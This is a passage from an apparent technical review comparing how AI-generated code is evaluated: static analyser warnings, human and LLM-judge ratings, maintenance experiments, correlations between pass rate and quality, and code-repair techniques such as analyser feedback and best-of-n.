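Kadam's own experiment is the strongest evidence that warnings mean harder maintenance. The paper, which also reviews 628 studies, tests techniques for improving code on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. Kadam drew 110 programs from each model before looking at any automatic scores, and rated all 440 for readability and maintainability on a 1-to-5 scale with a written description of each level. The ratings had a rank correlation (ρ) of −0.81 with SonarQube's count of maintainability issues, so programs with more warnings usually got lower ratings.

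Kadam is the paper's only author, so a second rater matters. An engineer who had not seen Kadam's ratings or the automatic scores rated 383 of the same programs. The table shows the agreement among the two human raters, SonarQube and two language models that also rated the code. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
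| --- | --- | --- |
| Kadam and SonarQube's issue count | −0.81 | |
| Kadam and the second rater | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Kadam and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Mean of both raters and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Human ratings and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.74 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Kadam's ratings correlated more closely with the warning count (0.81) than with the second rater's (0.66). This could mean that the count is a good measure and the second rater was less careful, or that someone who has spent months working with analysers tends to notice the problems they flag. The two correlations do not settle this, because they are compatible with a correlation between the second rater and SonarQube anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 1.

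The choice of programs may also have raised the correlation between warnings and ratings. The sample mixes a leading model with much weaker ones, which tend to write code that is worse in many ways. Any measure that separates strong models from weak ones would then match the ratings quite well, even if it were poor at comparing two programs of similar quality. Longer programs also have more warnings and are harder to read, which would raise the correlation for a raw count of warnings.

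Kadam's result is consistent with the weak results for complexity scores. Warnings can pick out the messiest programs in a varied set, but a difference of one or two warnings between two tidy functions is weak evidence of which is harder to maintain. The link also weakens when a model revises its code to satisfy the analyser, because warnings then fall without a matching gain in ratings.

### Language models as judges

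An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads a program and a set of criteria and returns a score. Unlike an analyser, it can consider whether a variable's name describes its contents or a comment explains anything. It is also much cheaper than a panel of developers.

In Kadam's experiment, the judges agreed with people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. This is about as much agreement as one could expect, since no judge can match both raters when they disagree. But Claude's scores correlated less with the mean of both human ratings than with Kadam's ratings alone (0.72 against 0.79), which suggests that Claude agreed less with the second rater than with Kadam.

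Other studies report much weaker agreement with people. Kadam cites CoReEval, a benchmark on which language models' readability scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.25 in Java and 0.02 in Python. An older readability model based on code features did slightly better in Java, at 0.31. The difference from Kadam's results could come from the models, instructions, raters or range of code quality. Because agreement in one study may not hold in another, evaluators need to check a language model's scores against human ratings on the programs they are evaluating.

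Judges also have known biases, several of which Kadam's review lists:

- They can favour an answer because of its position when they compare two.
- They tend to prefer longer answers. For explanations of code, judges preferred the longer ones and developers the shorter ones.
- They may prefer their own output. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models under test in Kadam's experiment, which is why Kadam added a judge from another company.
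- Their scores can change when somebody renames variables or adds comments, or when the prompt changes and the code does not.

Kadam's judges used length-controlled scoring, which is meant to remove the preference for longer answers. Sensitivity to names and comments is harder to assess. It is clearly a fault in a judge of correctness, because renaming `nums` in `getMinDistance` cannot change what the function returns. Kadam cites a study in which renaming variables shifted scores even when the judges first had to write tests. Because it used tests, that study was probably about correctness. But a better name does improve readability, and a good judge of readability should be able to tell a helpful comment from one that merely repeats the code, such as "add 1 to i".

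Instead of asking a model for a score, one can ask it whether a program has a particular code smell. Souza and colleagues took one candidate for each of nine smells from each of 30 Java projects, which left 268 candidates after they removed two duplicates. They had 76 developers decide whether each candidate was a real smell, and compared these decisions with the answers of GPT-5 mini and three openly available models. The models did well on smells that depend largely on size, such as a very long method or a very large class. Their results were mixed on smells that depend on how classes relate to each other, such as a method that uses data from another class more than data from its own.

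Combining the votes of the four models and two analysers gave the best balance of correct detections and false alarms for five of the nine smells, but produced more false alarms on the complex smells. A model can therefore help find smells that a line count alone nearly finds, but it is less reliable on the complex ones, where a team would most want a second opinion.

### Having someone change the code

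Ratings and reading times are still indirect measures of maintainability, which is how easily people can change a program. The direct test is to give people a program and a new requirement and see how well they make the change.

*MaintainCoder* (2025) introduces a benchmark, MaintainBench, that does this with a language model in place of the programmer. First, the system under test writes a program for the original task, and the researchers record static scores like the Maintainability Index. Then a fixed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, modifies the program to meet four kinds of new requirement: an added function, a changed interface, a different data structure and better error handling. Because the same model modifies every program, differences in the results should come from the programs.

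MaintainBench measures whether the modified program passes the tests for the new requirement (as pass@k, with k up to 5), how many lines the model had to change, and how similar the program's structure is before and after. It compares structure using the program's syntax tree, the grammatical breakdown that an analyser also uses.

The `min_index` example shows how a direct test can give a different result from an analyser. Suppose the program must now return the position of the nearest match instead of its distance. In ChatGPT's version, which has the unused-variable warning, the programmer only has to change the last line to `return min_index`. In the version without the unused variable, the programmer also has to add the two lines that create and update `min_index`. This is partly luck, and the leftover variable wouldn't help with most other changes, but an analyser has no information about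 which change will come next.

According to Kadam, the static scores were a poor guide to maintainability in MaintainCoder's experiments too. The Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions, and systems in which several model-based agents work together scored well on the index but lost correctness after a requirement changed.

MaintainBench's pass rate after a change partly measures the first attempt, because if the original program was wrong, the modified one will probably fail as well. A strong model could also ignore the original program and write a new one, especially for a short task. Its pass rate would then depend little on the original code, though the number of changed lines still would. Code that is easy for GPT-4o-mini to modify also may not be easy for a person, since a model does not get tired of reading long functions.

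In *Echoes of AI*, Borg and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants were each randomly assigned one of these solutions to develop further without AI. If AI assistants produce code that is harder to maintain, the participants who inherited that code should have had more trouble.

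Borg and colleagues detected no systematic advantage or disadvantage for code written with an assistant, and saw no consistent warning signs in their measures. Their study is the most direct evidence here about maintenance by people, and it does not support the idea that code written with an assistant is generally harder to change.

However, it does not rule out a moderate effect. If the 151 people were split evenly across two phases and two conditions, each group would have about 38. A study with groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations, and it would often miss a smaller one.

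The experiment also differs from the LeetCode studies because a developer using an assistant can reject a suggestion, rename a variable or delete a leftover line before finishing, whereas Liu and colleagues analysed ChatGPT's unedited programs. The result therefore applies to developers working with 2025 assistants on one application, and is weaker evidence about code that nobody reviewed.

Each solution in the experiment also went through only one round of further development. Borg and colleagues name two risks that might take longer to appear: assistants may add far more code than a project needs, and developers who leave more of the thinking to them may understand their own software less well. The first risk is a particular concern when an agent keeps extending its own code.

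## Comparing assistants on pass rate and quality together

Most studies that compare the quality of assistants' code rely on warnings, which are only a rough guide to how hard code is to maintain. If the assistant with the highest pass rate also wrote the code with the fewest warnings, a buyer could choose by pass rate alone. Of the three studies that have looked for this link, one reports no direct correlation, one reports a correlation close to zero, and one reports an almost perfect correlation.

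### Three studies, three answers

For the 2025 study *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, researchers at Sonar (formerly SonarSource) had five models write Java programs for 4,442 tasks and ran SonarQube's default set of about 550 rules on every program. Only the tasks from MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval and the similar collection MBPP into other languages, came with tests. HumanEval has 164 tasks and MBPP fewer than 1,000, so at least 73% of the programs never ran. The researchers report "no direct correlation" between how many tasks a model solves and how many issues SonarQube finds in its programs that pass the tests. Sonar sells SonarQube and benefits from the message that tests are not enough, so the calculation deserves a close look.

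Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026), in *Benchmarking the Titans*, tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3 on 85 HumanEval tasks translated into C#. Each model wrote one program per task. They measured correctness as the share of a task's checks that a program passed, and combined five measurements into a quality score from 0 to 100. Across the 340 programs, the correlation between correctness and quality was 0.075, which is not statistically significant.

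Kadam compared thirteen models, ranging from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. Kadam measured pass@1 on problems from programming contests held after July 1, 2026, and counted maintainability warnings in code written for other tasks, taken from the code-quality benchmarks RACE and NoFunEval. Models that solved more contest problems had fewer warnings per thousand lines (correlation −0.96). Quality ratings given by a language model also rose with contest pass@1 (0.90), but two measures of how fast the programs run were only weakly correlated with it (0.15 and 0.22).

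| Study | What the correlation compares | Range of correctness | Programs checked for quality | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar's study | 5 models | 60–77% of tested tasks solved | All, including untested ones | No "direct" correlation |
| Ghalandarian and colleagues | 340 programs | 96–99% of checks passed, by model | All | 0.075 |
| Kadam | 13 models | 22–70% of contest problems solved | All, on different tasks | −0.96 |

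Kadam's figure is negative because it relates pass@1 to warnings, and fewer warnings are better. In the C# study a higher quality score is better, so a strong link there would have been positive.

### Recalculating the Java result

The abstract of Sonar's study describes the measure as the number of issues in solutions that passed their tests, but the published "issues per passing task" is the number of issues in all 4,442 programs divided by an estimated number of passes. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77.04% of the tested tasks, so its estimate is 0.7704 × 4,442 = 3,422 passes, and its 7,225 issues divided by 3,422 is 2.11. The measure therefore includes issues in failed and untested programs, and it assumes that the models would pass the untested tasks at the same rate as the short exercises that were tested.

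The table adds two figures that follow from the published totals, the lines of code and the issues per program.

| Model | Pass@1 | Lines per program | Issues per program | Issues "per passing task" | Issues per thousand lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 1.63 | 2.11 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 1.48 | 2.04 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 26.1 |
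| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 1.16 | 1.89 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 0.88 | 1.45 | 32.4 |

Across these five models, pass@1 has a correlation of 0.78 with issues per passing task and −0.89 with issues per thousand lines, so stronger models tend to have more issues per passing task but fewer per thousand lines. Kadam used issues per thousand lines, and in Sonar's guide to its metrics, lower values of this measure also mean cleaner code. The correlation between pass@1 and code smells per thousand lines is −0.87. Code smells are the issues closest to Kadam's maintainability warnings, so the two studies agree when the same kind of measure is used.

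Five models are too few to establish much, though, because a correlation of 0.78 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to nearly 1.

It is also debatable whether Claude Sonnet 4's code was cleaner than OpenCoder's. Its programs had fewer issues per line, but they were three times as long and had nearly twice as many issues each, so a maintainer has more to read and fix. Kadam's data don't have this ambiguity, at least for the four models with published program lengths. Claude Opus 5.5's programs averaged 31 lines and 0.67 maintainability warnings, while gpt-oss-120b's averaged 45 lines and 1.31 warnings. The two Gemma models fell in between on both measures.

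### Why the C# correlation is so small

Of the 340 C# programs, 324 passed every check, so the result depends on 16 failures. When almost every program is correct, quality has little variation in correctness to follow. A rough formula shows how much this matters. If p is the share of programs that failed and d is the gap in quality between correct and failed programs, measured in standard deviations, the correlation is approximately

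r ≈ d × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is 16/340, or 0.047, and the square root is 0.21. Even if failed programs scored a full standard deviation lower on quality, which would be a large gap, the correlation would be only about 0.21. The observed 0.075 corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. (This treats each program as simply right or wrong, while the study used the share of checks passed.)

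The few failed programs also show no consistent link between correctness and quality score. GPT-4's six failures averaged 22, against 40 for its correct programs. Gemini's two failures averaged 44, above its overall mean of 40.

Correctness is one of the five parts of the quality score, which pushes up the correlation between the two. The correlation between correctness and the other four parts must therefore be lower than 0.075 and may be negative. Ghalandarian and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a check without correctness for future work. They describe the fifth part as running speed in one place and as "professionalism", meaning documentation comments and checks for missing values, in another. They also state that ranking the models by correctness and by quality gives completely reversed orders, but Gemini comes first on correctness and second on quality. Claude wrote the simplest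 code by a wide margin, with an average cyclomatic complexity of 2.5 against GPT-4's 5.2, but got the lowest quality score.

### Single programs and whole models

Even a perfect version of the C# study might have found a weak correlation, because it compared programs, not models. The 2023 ChatGPT study is a useful check because 1,310 of its 4,066 programs failed. Of the accepted programs, 55% had no warning, compared with 48% of the failed ones. That is a correlation of 0.07 between passing and having no warning, almost the same as in the C# study.

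Whether a program has a warning depends heavily on the task, the language and chance. Ghalandarian and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 between the complexity of two models' programs for the same tasks, so a task that leads one model to write complex code usually does the same to the others. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of this variation and leaves the differences between the models themselves. Newer or larger models tend to be better at many things, so average pass rate and quality can correlate almost perfectly across thirteen models even though, for any one model, passing the tests is a very weak predictor of whether a program is clean.

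Someone choosing between a strong and a weak model can expect the strong one to write tidier code on average, but they can infer almost nothing about how tidy a particular function is from the fact that it passed its tests.

### How far Kadam's correlation can be trusted

A wide range of models makes a strong correlation more likely, and Kadam's range is very wide. This does not fully explain the correlation, however. Without the three weakest models, which solved 22–28% of the contest problems, the correlation across the other ten is still −0.93.

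The correlation is less helpful for choosing among the three leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69.8% of the contest problems and had 21.4 warnings per thousand lines, Gemini 4 Argon solved 67.4% and had 21.1, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 66.8% and had 22.6. The largest gap in warnings is 1.5, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 1.8 that Kadam gives for differences between techniques with Opus.

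Kadam also counted warnings in every program, whether or not it worked, and lists this as a limitation. This could favor either strong or weak models. ChatGPT's failed programs had warnings more often than its accepted ones, and if that is true of most models, counting them exaggerates the advantage of strong models. But a model whose programs mostly fail can also look tidy, as Stable-Code did in Arefin's study.

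The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. According to Kadam, RACE and NoFunEval measure whether code meets a requirement, not the quality of the code a model writes by default. A model that follows instructions well will do better on such tasks and probably on contests too. *Beyond Correctness* (2024), which introduced RACE, reported a correlation above 0.85 between readability and correctness, and instruction following may explain it.

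The relationship between pass rate and code quality can reverse on different tasks. Huang and colleagues found that models with higher pass rates usually had fewer Pylint warnings on HumanEval, but on LiveCodeBench they tended to have more warnings per program about conventions and code structure, partly because their programs were longer.

### When equally tidy models look different

Sonar and Kadam each counted warnings for all models on the same tasks. This is fair in one respect, but it meant including failed programs. Counting only accepted programs avoids this, but then each model is measured on a different set of tasks.

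Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks are easy and 40 are hard. Two models write equally tidy code. For both, 30% of accepted programs on easy tasks have a warning, as do 60% on hard tasks, where solutions are longer. Both models solve all the easy tasks, but Model A solves 10 of the hard ones and Model B solves 30.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks solved | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, with a warning | 18 | 18 |
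| Hard tasks solved | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, with a warning | 6 | 18 |
| All tasks solved | 70 | 90 |
| Of these, with a warning | 24 (34%) | 36 (40%) |

B seems to write worse code only because it solved 20 more hard tasks. This is a *selection effect*, because only programs that pass the tests count, and the stronger model's passing programs come from a harder mix of tasks.

The remedy is to compare the models on tasks that both solved. If B solved every task A solved, the shared set has 60 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and each model's code has warnings on 24 of the 70.

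Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared the quality of older and newer models' fixes on issues that both had fixed in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 133 issues and the older Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 108, but they had only 71 in common. Comparing all their fixes would have included 62 issues that only Opus fixed and 37 that only Sonnet fixed. DeepSeek V3.2 also fixed more issues than the older DeepSeek R1, and they had 56 in common. On the shared issues, two code analysers, CodeQL and CodeScene, found no significant difference in quality within either pair after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

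That result fits poorly with Kadam's strong correlation but does not directly contradict it. Sun and colleagues counted the warnings that a fix added to or removed from an existing project, and CodeQL found no difference between most pairs of fixes. When the difference is usually zero, detecting a moderate gap takes many more than 56 or 71 tasks.

The set of tasks that every model solved also shrinks as models are added. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether working code is also secure, all six models wrote working code for only 271 of 450 tasks. One analysis included only scenarios that every model solved at three sizes, from a single function to a whole repository, which left 52 of 150. A rate of 25% measured on 52 programs has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The shared tasks are also easier, since even the weakest model had to solve them, so they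 provide little evidence about hard tasks.

Another method is to keep all the accepted programs, calculate each model's warning rate separately for easy and hard tasks, and weight the two rates by each group's share of all tasks. In the example, both models get 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 42%. This method needs reliable difficulty labels, and it removes only part of the selection effect, because the 10 hard tasks that A solved are probably the easiest of the 40.

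### The share of tasks solved without a warning

The *joint score* combines pass rate and code quality in one number, the share of all tasks that a model solves with a program that has no warnings. In the example, A scores 46% (70 − 24) and B scores 54% (90 − 36). The selection effect does not arise, because both scores are out of the same 100 tasks and B's extra clean solutions count toward its score.

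In the 2023 study, 1,243 of ChatGPT's 2,756 accepted programs (45%) had a warning, which leaves 1,513 clean ones. The joint score is 1,513 / 4,066 = 37%, compared with a pass rate of 68%.

The joint score treats every warning alike, so it doesn't measure how much the warnings matter. A missing blank line lowers the score as much as a variable that replaces a built-in function, and one warning in a program lowers it as much as twenty. The score can therefore depend on a single convention. ChatGPT's pass rate was slightly higher in Java than in Python (69% against 66%), but its joint score was lower (about 33% against 42%). The Checkstyle rule against declaring several variables in one statement may again be the reason.

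Measures that count all issues equally can also fail to show differences in severity. In Sonar's study, Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher pass rate and fewer issues per thousand lines than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But SonarQube gave its most severe rating, "blocker", to 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's 423 bugs and 7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 352, or about 58 bugs compared with 25.

A wrong program also lowers the joint score as much as a correct one with a warning, though most users would want to know which they were getting. A model that passed only 40% of its tasks, with clean code in 93% of those, would match ChatGPT's 37%.

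The gap between the pass rate and the joint score can nearly vanish under a different definition of a quality failure. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) evaluates solutions with tests and a rubric, a list of quality criteria. In one set of 8,707 attempts, 27.8% passed the tests and 27.3% passed both. The rubric rejected only 50 of 2,423 working solutions, or 2%. In a smaller set from the same benchmark, it rejected 13 of 103, or 13%. For ChatGPT, any warning was enough to reject a solution, and this rule rejected 45% of working solutions. Joint scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same quality rules.

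FrontierCode, a benchmark of larger programming tasks, reports a joint score for correctness and quality alongside the share of correct solutions. In Kadam's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 59.2% to 53.1% when quality counted, Gemini 4 Argon from 54.5% to 46.9%, and MiniMax M3 from 15.8% to 14.6%. All thirteen models kept the same rank. Counting quality lowered each model's score by 8% to 15% of its correct rate, with no clear trend from weak models to strong ones. On this measure, the correct solutions of strong models were not noticeably better than those of weak models. However, the strong models had also solved harder tasks, which may hide a real advantage in quality.

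### What to report for each assistant

No single figure is enough to compare assistants, but reporting a few together would prevent most of the misreadings above. The table lists them, with ChatGPT's 2023 values where they exist.

| Figure | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Reason to report it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@1, split by difficulty | 68% overall; in Python, 89% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones | Shows how often the code works, and lets others adjust for a different mix of tasks |
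| Verdicts of the failed programs | 83% wrong outputs, 14% crashes or compilation errors, 4% timeouts | Users notice a crash more easily than a wrong number |
| Warnings in accepted programs, per program and per thousand lines | 45% had a warning; no rate per thousand lines | Separates the amount of cleaning up from the density of problems |
| Warnings on tasks that every compared assistant solved, and the number of such tasks | Not available for one assistant | Removes the selection effect |
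| Warnings by kind, with the list of rules | About 60% of the common Python warnings concerned conventions | Shows whether a gap reflects likely defects or habits |
| Joint score | 37% | Gives one total out of all tasks, so that solving more hard tasks is not a disadvantage |

Kadam recommends reporting quality both for all outputs and for correct ones alone, even when there is no difference. The figures for all outputs are still useful because they show whether a model's failures affect its quality score. Huang and colleagues suggest using quality mainly as a second criterion, for models with similar pass rates. That makes sense for a developer choosing a model, since a clean program that returns the wrong answer is of little use.

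The more important criterion can depend on how the code will be used. For a script that somebody runs once and deletes, the pass rate matters far more than the warnings. For code that a team will keep for years, an assistant with a slightly lower pass rate and far fewer likely defects may be the better choice, if the team's tests are good enough to catch the extra failures. If the assistants differ in quality mostly on spacing and naming conventions, an automatic formatter can remove much of the difference, and the choice should depend on the pass rate.

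## Asking a model to repair its code

Someone who gets a program with an unused variable like `min_index` can ask the same model for better code. Researchers have tried asking for clean code in the original prompt, telling the model afterwards that something is wrong, and sending back the analyser's warnings or the error message.

### The repair experiment of 2023

Liu and colleagues tried the second and third methods on the faulty programs from their LeetCode study. In the plain request, they told ChatGPT that its code had quality issues and asked for a better implementation. In the detailed request, they also listed the analysers' warnings or the runtime error. They counted a problem as fixed if it no longer occurred in the new program.

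ChatGPT fixed between about 20% and 60% of the problems, depending on the language, the request and the kind of problem. The detailed request worked better for style and maintainability problems, and with it ChatGPT fixed just over 60% of those in Python. The plain request worked better for crashes, wrong outputs and slow programs. Its best result was on slow Java programs, where ChatGPT fixed slightly more than 60%.

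Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the messages. A style warning gives the line and often the fix, such as replacing one kind of loop with another. For most slow programs, the only message was "TIMEOUT". For the stair-climbing program that returned 25, the message gave the prices and the expected answer, 15, but not where the calculation went wrong. They suspect such messages acted as noise and led ChatGPT to wrong fixes.

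The plain request lost its advantage when they repeated the process. They took 402 tasks that LeetCode published in 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended, and gave feedback for up to four rounds, stopping early once a program had no problems left. Pass rates mostly rose in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while the share of programs without style problems kept rising. By the later rounds, the detailed request had produced clearly more programs with no problems of any kind.

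The fix rate leaves out new problems that a repair introduces. These were more common after the plain request, which sometimes led ChatGPT to write a completely different program. An example is LeetCode 1323, *Maximum 69 Number*, where the task is to make the largest possible number by changing at most one digit of a number made up of 6s and 9s. The solution is to change the leftmost 6 to a 9.

ChatGPT's first Java program did this correctly. It split the number into a list of digits, changed the first 6, and put the digits back together in a second loop. The analyser's only complaint was that the second loop could go through the digits directly instead of counting positions. When ChatGPT received this warning, it rewrote the loop and changed almost nothing else. When it received the plain request, it replaced the working program with a faulty one. Translated into Python and condensed, the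 new program is:

```python
def maximum69Number(num):
    place = int(math.log10(num))          # position of the first digit
    rest = num
    while rest > 0 and rest % 10 != 6:    # look for a 6, last digit first
        rest //= 10
        place -= 1
    return num + 3 * int(10 ** place)
```

The idea is sound, because adding 3 to a 6 gives 9. The variable `place` should hold the position of the leftmost 6, where 0 is the last digit. But the loop searches the digits from the right while `place` counts down from the left. For 9996, the loop finds a 6 immediately, when `place` is still 3, so the program adds 3,000 and returns 12996 instead of 9999. For 9669, the program happens to return the right answer, 9969.

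The new program has no loop over the positions of a list, so the original warning is gone. ChatGPT fixed that problem by the study's definition, but it also broke the program.

The experiment also does not show how much the feedback helped. A model that solves a task half the time would fix about half of its failures on a second attempt without any feedback. At temperature 0, repeating the original prompt would have produced nearly the same program, but any change to the prompt can produce a different one. Measuring the effect of the feedback would require comparing repairs made with it to the same number of new attempts made without it.

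### Giving every technique the same number of calls

Kadam made this comparison in 2026, using *best-of-n* as the baseline. This method generates n programs for a task and keeps the one that a rule ranks highest. Suppose four programs for the same task have 5, 2, 4 and 3 warnings. A single attempt would have 3.5 warnings on average, but keeping the program with the fewest gives 2. The improvement comes entirely from selection, because the model received no feedback.

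The ranking rule first discarded programs that failed the worked examples in the prompt, then ranked the rest by how few findings they had from Pylint and two security tools, weighted by importance. It never used the hidden tests.

Each of the other techniques had the same budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 model calls per task, and writing a critique or a review counted as a call. Six of them need no training:

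- *Quality instruction*: the prompt names the quality to aim for.
- *Planning*: the model outlines the program's structure before writing it.
- *Analyser feedback*: the model receives up to three findings per round and revises its program. The revision replaces the old version only if it passes the worked examples and has fewer findings.
- *Self-critique*: the model criticises its own program and then revises it.
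- *Reviewer*: the same model reviews the program in a separate conversation, with a list of criteria.
- *Retrieval*: the prompt includes passages from a style guide and examples of secure code.

The techniques that change only the prompt used any extra calls to generate more programs, and the same ranking rule chose one of them. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 with four calls per task, except in the first row, which shows a single attempt. The two correctness columns show pass@1 in percent, on HumanEval+ and on programming contests held after the model's training.

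| Technique | Warnings per thousand lines | Cognitive complexity per function | LLM judge (1–5) | HumanEval+ | New contests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 21.37 | 7.68 | 4.30 | 96.40 | 69.82 |
| Quality instruction | 20.01 | 7.53 | 4.42 | 99.10 | 68.71 |
| Planning | 18.71 | 7.32 | 4.59 | 91.41 | 69.77 |
| Analyser feedback | 7.81 | 7.75 | 4.53 | 90.23 | 72.17 |
| Self-critique | 20.45 | 7.54 | 4.31 | 89.50 | 67.93 |
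| Reviewer | 17.80 | 7.01 | 4.47 | 95.81 | 65.86 |
| Retrieval | 17.32 | 7.66 | 4.52 | 89.75 | 72.74 |
| Best-of-4 | 15.32 | 7.26 | 4.73 | 98.11 | 68.03 |

Analyser feedback removed 63% of the warnings that a single attempt had, with a range of 61% to 64% across the four models in the experiment. Best-of-4, which asks the model four times and picks one program, removed only 28% on Opus. But its code got a higher score from the LLM judge than analyser feedback did (4.73 against 4.53) and had lower cognitive complexity (7.26 against 7.75). Both differences exceed the margin of error. The judge still gave code repaired with analyser feedback a higher score than code from a single attempt. Best-of-4 did better than analyser feedback on every measure in the table except the warning count and the contests, and the difference in the contests is too small to matter.

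The warning count favours analyser feedback. SonarQube produces the count partly from imported Pylint and security tool reports, and the model was told to remove the findings in those reports.

The evidence that the judge's preference reflects real quality is weaker. Opus was judging its own code, although GPT-6.1 Sol also scored analyser feedback below best-of-4 on three of the four models. People rated analyser feedback 0.14 points lower on the five-point scale, within the 0.26 margin of error. The techniques with several rounds stopped early and used only about 60% of their calls on average, which gives best-of-4 an advantage. So the experiment does not establish that analyser feedback makes code harder to read than best-of-4 does, but there is no sign that removing so many more warnings made it easier to read.

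The other five techniques did worse than best-of-4 on warnings, too. Self-critique, for example, left 4.2 to 5.4 more warnings per thousand lines than best-of-4, depending on the model. An evaluator who compared self-critique only with a single attempt would have seen a small improvement and might have credited the critique for it.

### Asking for quality in the prompt

With just one call, the quality instruction raised warnings per thousand lines on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so warnings per program rose as well. The LLM judge's ratings showed little or no improvement. The instruction looks slightly better than a single attempt in the table because that result also involved choosing among four programs.

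A likely reason is that a model asked for good code adds extra checks and helper functions, for example, which give an analyser more to flag. The tasks also already contained a requirement such as a naming rule or a length limit, so Kadam measured the effect of adding a general instruction to a prompt that already mentions quality. The effect could differ for prompts that don't mention it.

Other studies that Kadam reviews have mixed results. In one, telling the model to act as a developer who follows best practices for maintainability reduced Pylint findings and complexity but slightly lowered correctness. Showing the model a few worked examples raised correctness but added code smells. On the RACE benchmark, when prompts made five requirements at once, almost every model produced close to no programs that were correct and met all five.

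### Sixty-six published techniques

Kadam's ten techniques, which include best-of-n and three forms of training, are a small sample of the literature. In a second experiment, Kadam therefore ran 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 15 aimed to improve readability and maintainability, 22 speed and 29 security. Kadam reimplemented or adapted each one and, where possible, first checked it against a result its authors had published.

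In 51 of 66 comparisons, a technique beat a single attempt on the measures it was designed to improve. Against best-of-n with about four calls, a technique was better by more than the margin of error in only one comparison, worse in 22, and too close to call in 43. One or two such wins in 66 comparisons would occur by chance, so the single win is weak evidence of a real improvement. A technique that does nothing for a mid-sized open model might still help a stronger one, but a paper claiming this would need to compare the technique with best-of-n.

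Few authors make that comparison, and many don't report correctness either. Kadam's review counts 561 results in which a technique improved the quality it targeted. Correctness also improved in 257 of them, and it stayed the same, fell or varied in 143. In the other 161, the authors did not report correctness.

### Correctness after a repair

In Kadam's experiment, analyser feedback reduced Opus's pass@1 on HumanEval+ from 96.40% to 90.23%, a loss of about 10 of the 164 tasks. Pass@1 also fell by 9.9 points for Gemma 4 31B and 5.1 for the smaller Gemma model, but rose by 3.6 for gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the four on this benchmark. The losses occurred even though every accepted revision had passed the worked examples. A few examples are a weak safeguard. For instance, a check that used only 9669 would have accepted the incorrect *Maximum 69 Number* program.

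On contests held after the models' training, however, no technique raised or lowered any model's pass@1 by more than the margin of error, which is about 6 points. A small loss could have gone unnoticed, but a loss as large as the 10-point loss on Gemma 4 31B would have been visible.

Kadam offers two explanations for the losses on HumanEval+. The first is contamination. A model that remembers a correct solution will often write it on the first attempt, and revision can then only move it away from that solution. The second is that when a model already solves 96% of the tasks, revision can fix at most the remaining 4% but can break any of the correct solutions. Results on the new contests can't show which explanation is right, because no model comes close to solving all of the contest problems.

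Analyser feedback lowered Opus's score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 larger tasks in real code repositories. Opus solved 75.2% of them with a single attempt and 66.2% with the feedback. The tasks became public about a month after its training data ended. Planning, self-critique and retrieval also lowered its score, by 7 to 8 points. None of the other models in the experiment showed a clear loss on DeepSWE.

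Best-of-n also has a correctness problem, since its pass@1 on HumanEval+ fell on both Gemma models as it drew more programs. When several programs pass the worked examples, the ranking rule picks the one with the fewest findings, which may be the one that omits the code for an unusual input. Drawing more programs gives it more chances to pick such a program.

### Why a lower warning count can mislead

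In ordinary code, warnings and poor readability tend to occur together, because a hurried or unskilled author produces both. But removing the warnings does not necessarily make the code more readable. For example, deleting the unused variable `min_index` removes a Pylint warning and makes the function slightly clearer. Renaming it `_min_index` also removes the warning, because the underscore marks the variable as deliberately unused, but a reader will still wonder why it is there.

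The most extreme way to remove warnings is to remove the code. Kadam cites a case in which practically empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index and had no code smells. The formula for the index makes this unsurprising. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) gives the version that Microsoft added to its Visual Studio software in 2011:

index = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100/171)

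Here V is Halstead volume, C is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines and ln is the natural logarithm. A ten-line function with a volume of 150 and a complexity of 4 scores 62. A single line that returns 0 has a volume of about 2 and a complexity of 1, and it scores 98. Of the 35-point difference, 22 points come from the number of lines, 13 from the volume and less than half a point from the complexity. Deleting code is therefore the easiest way to raise the index, regardless of what the code does.

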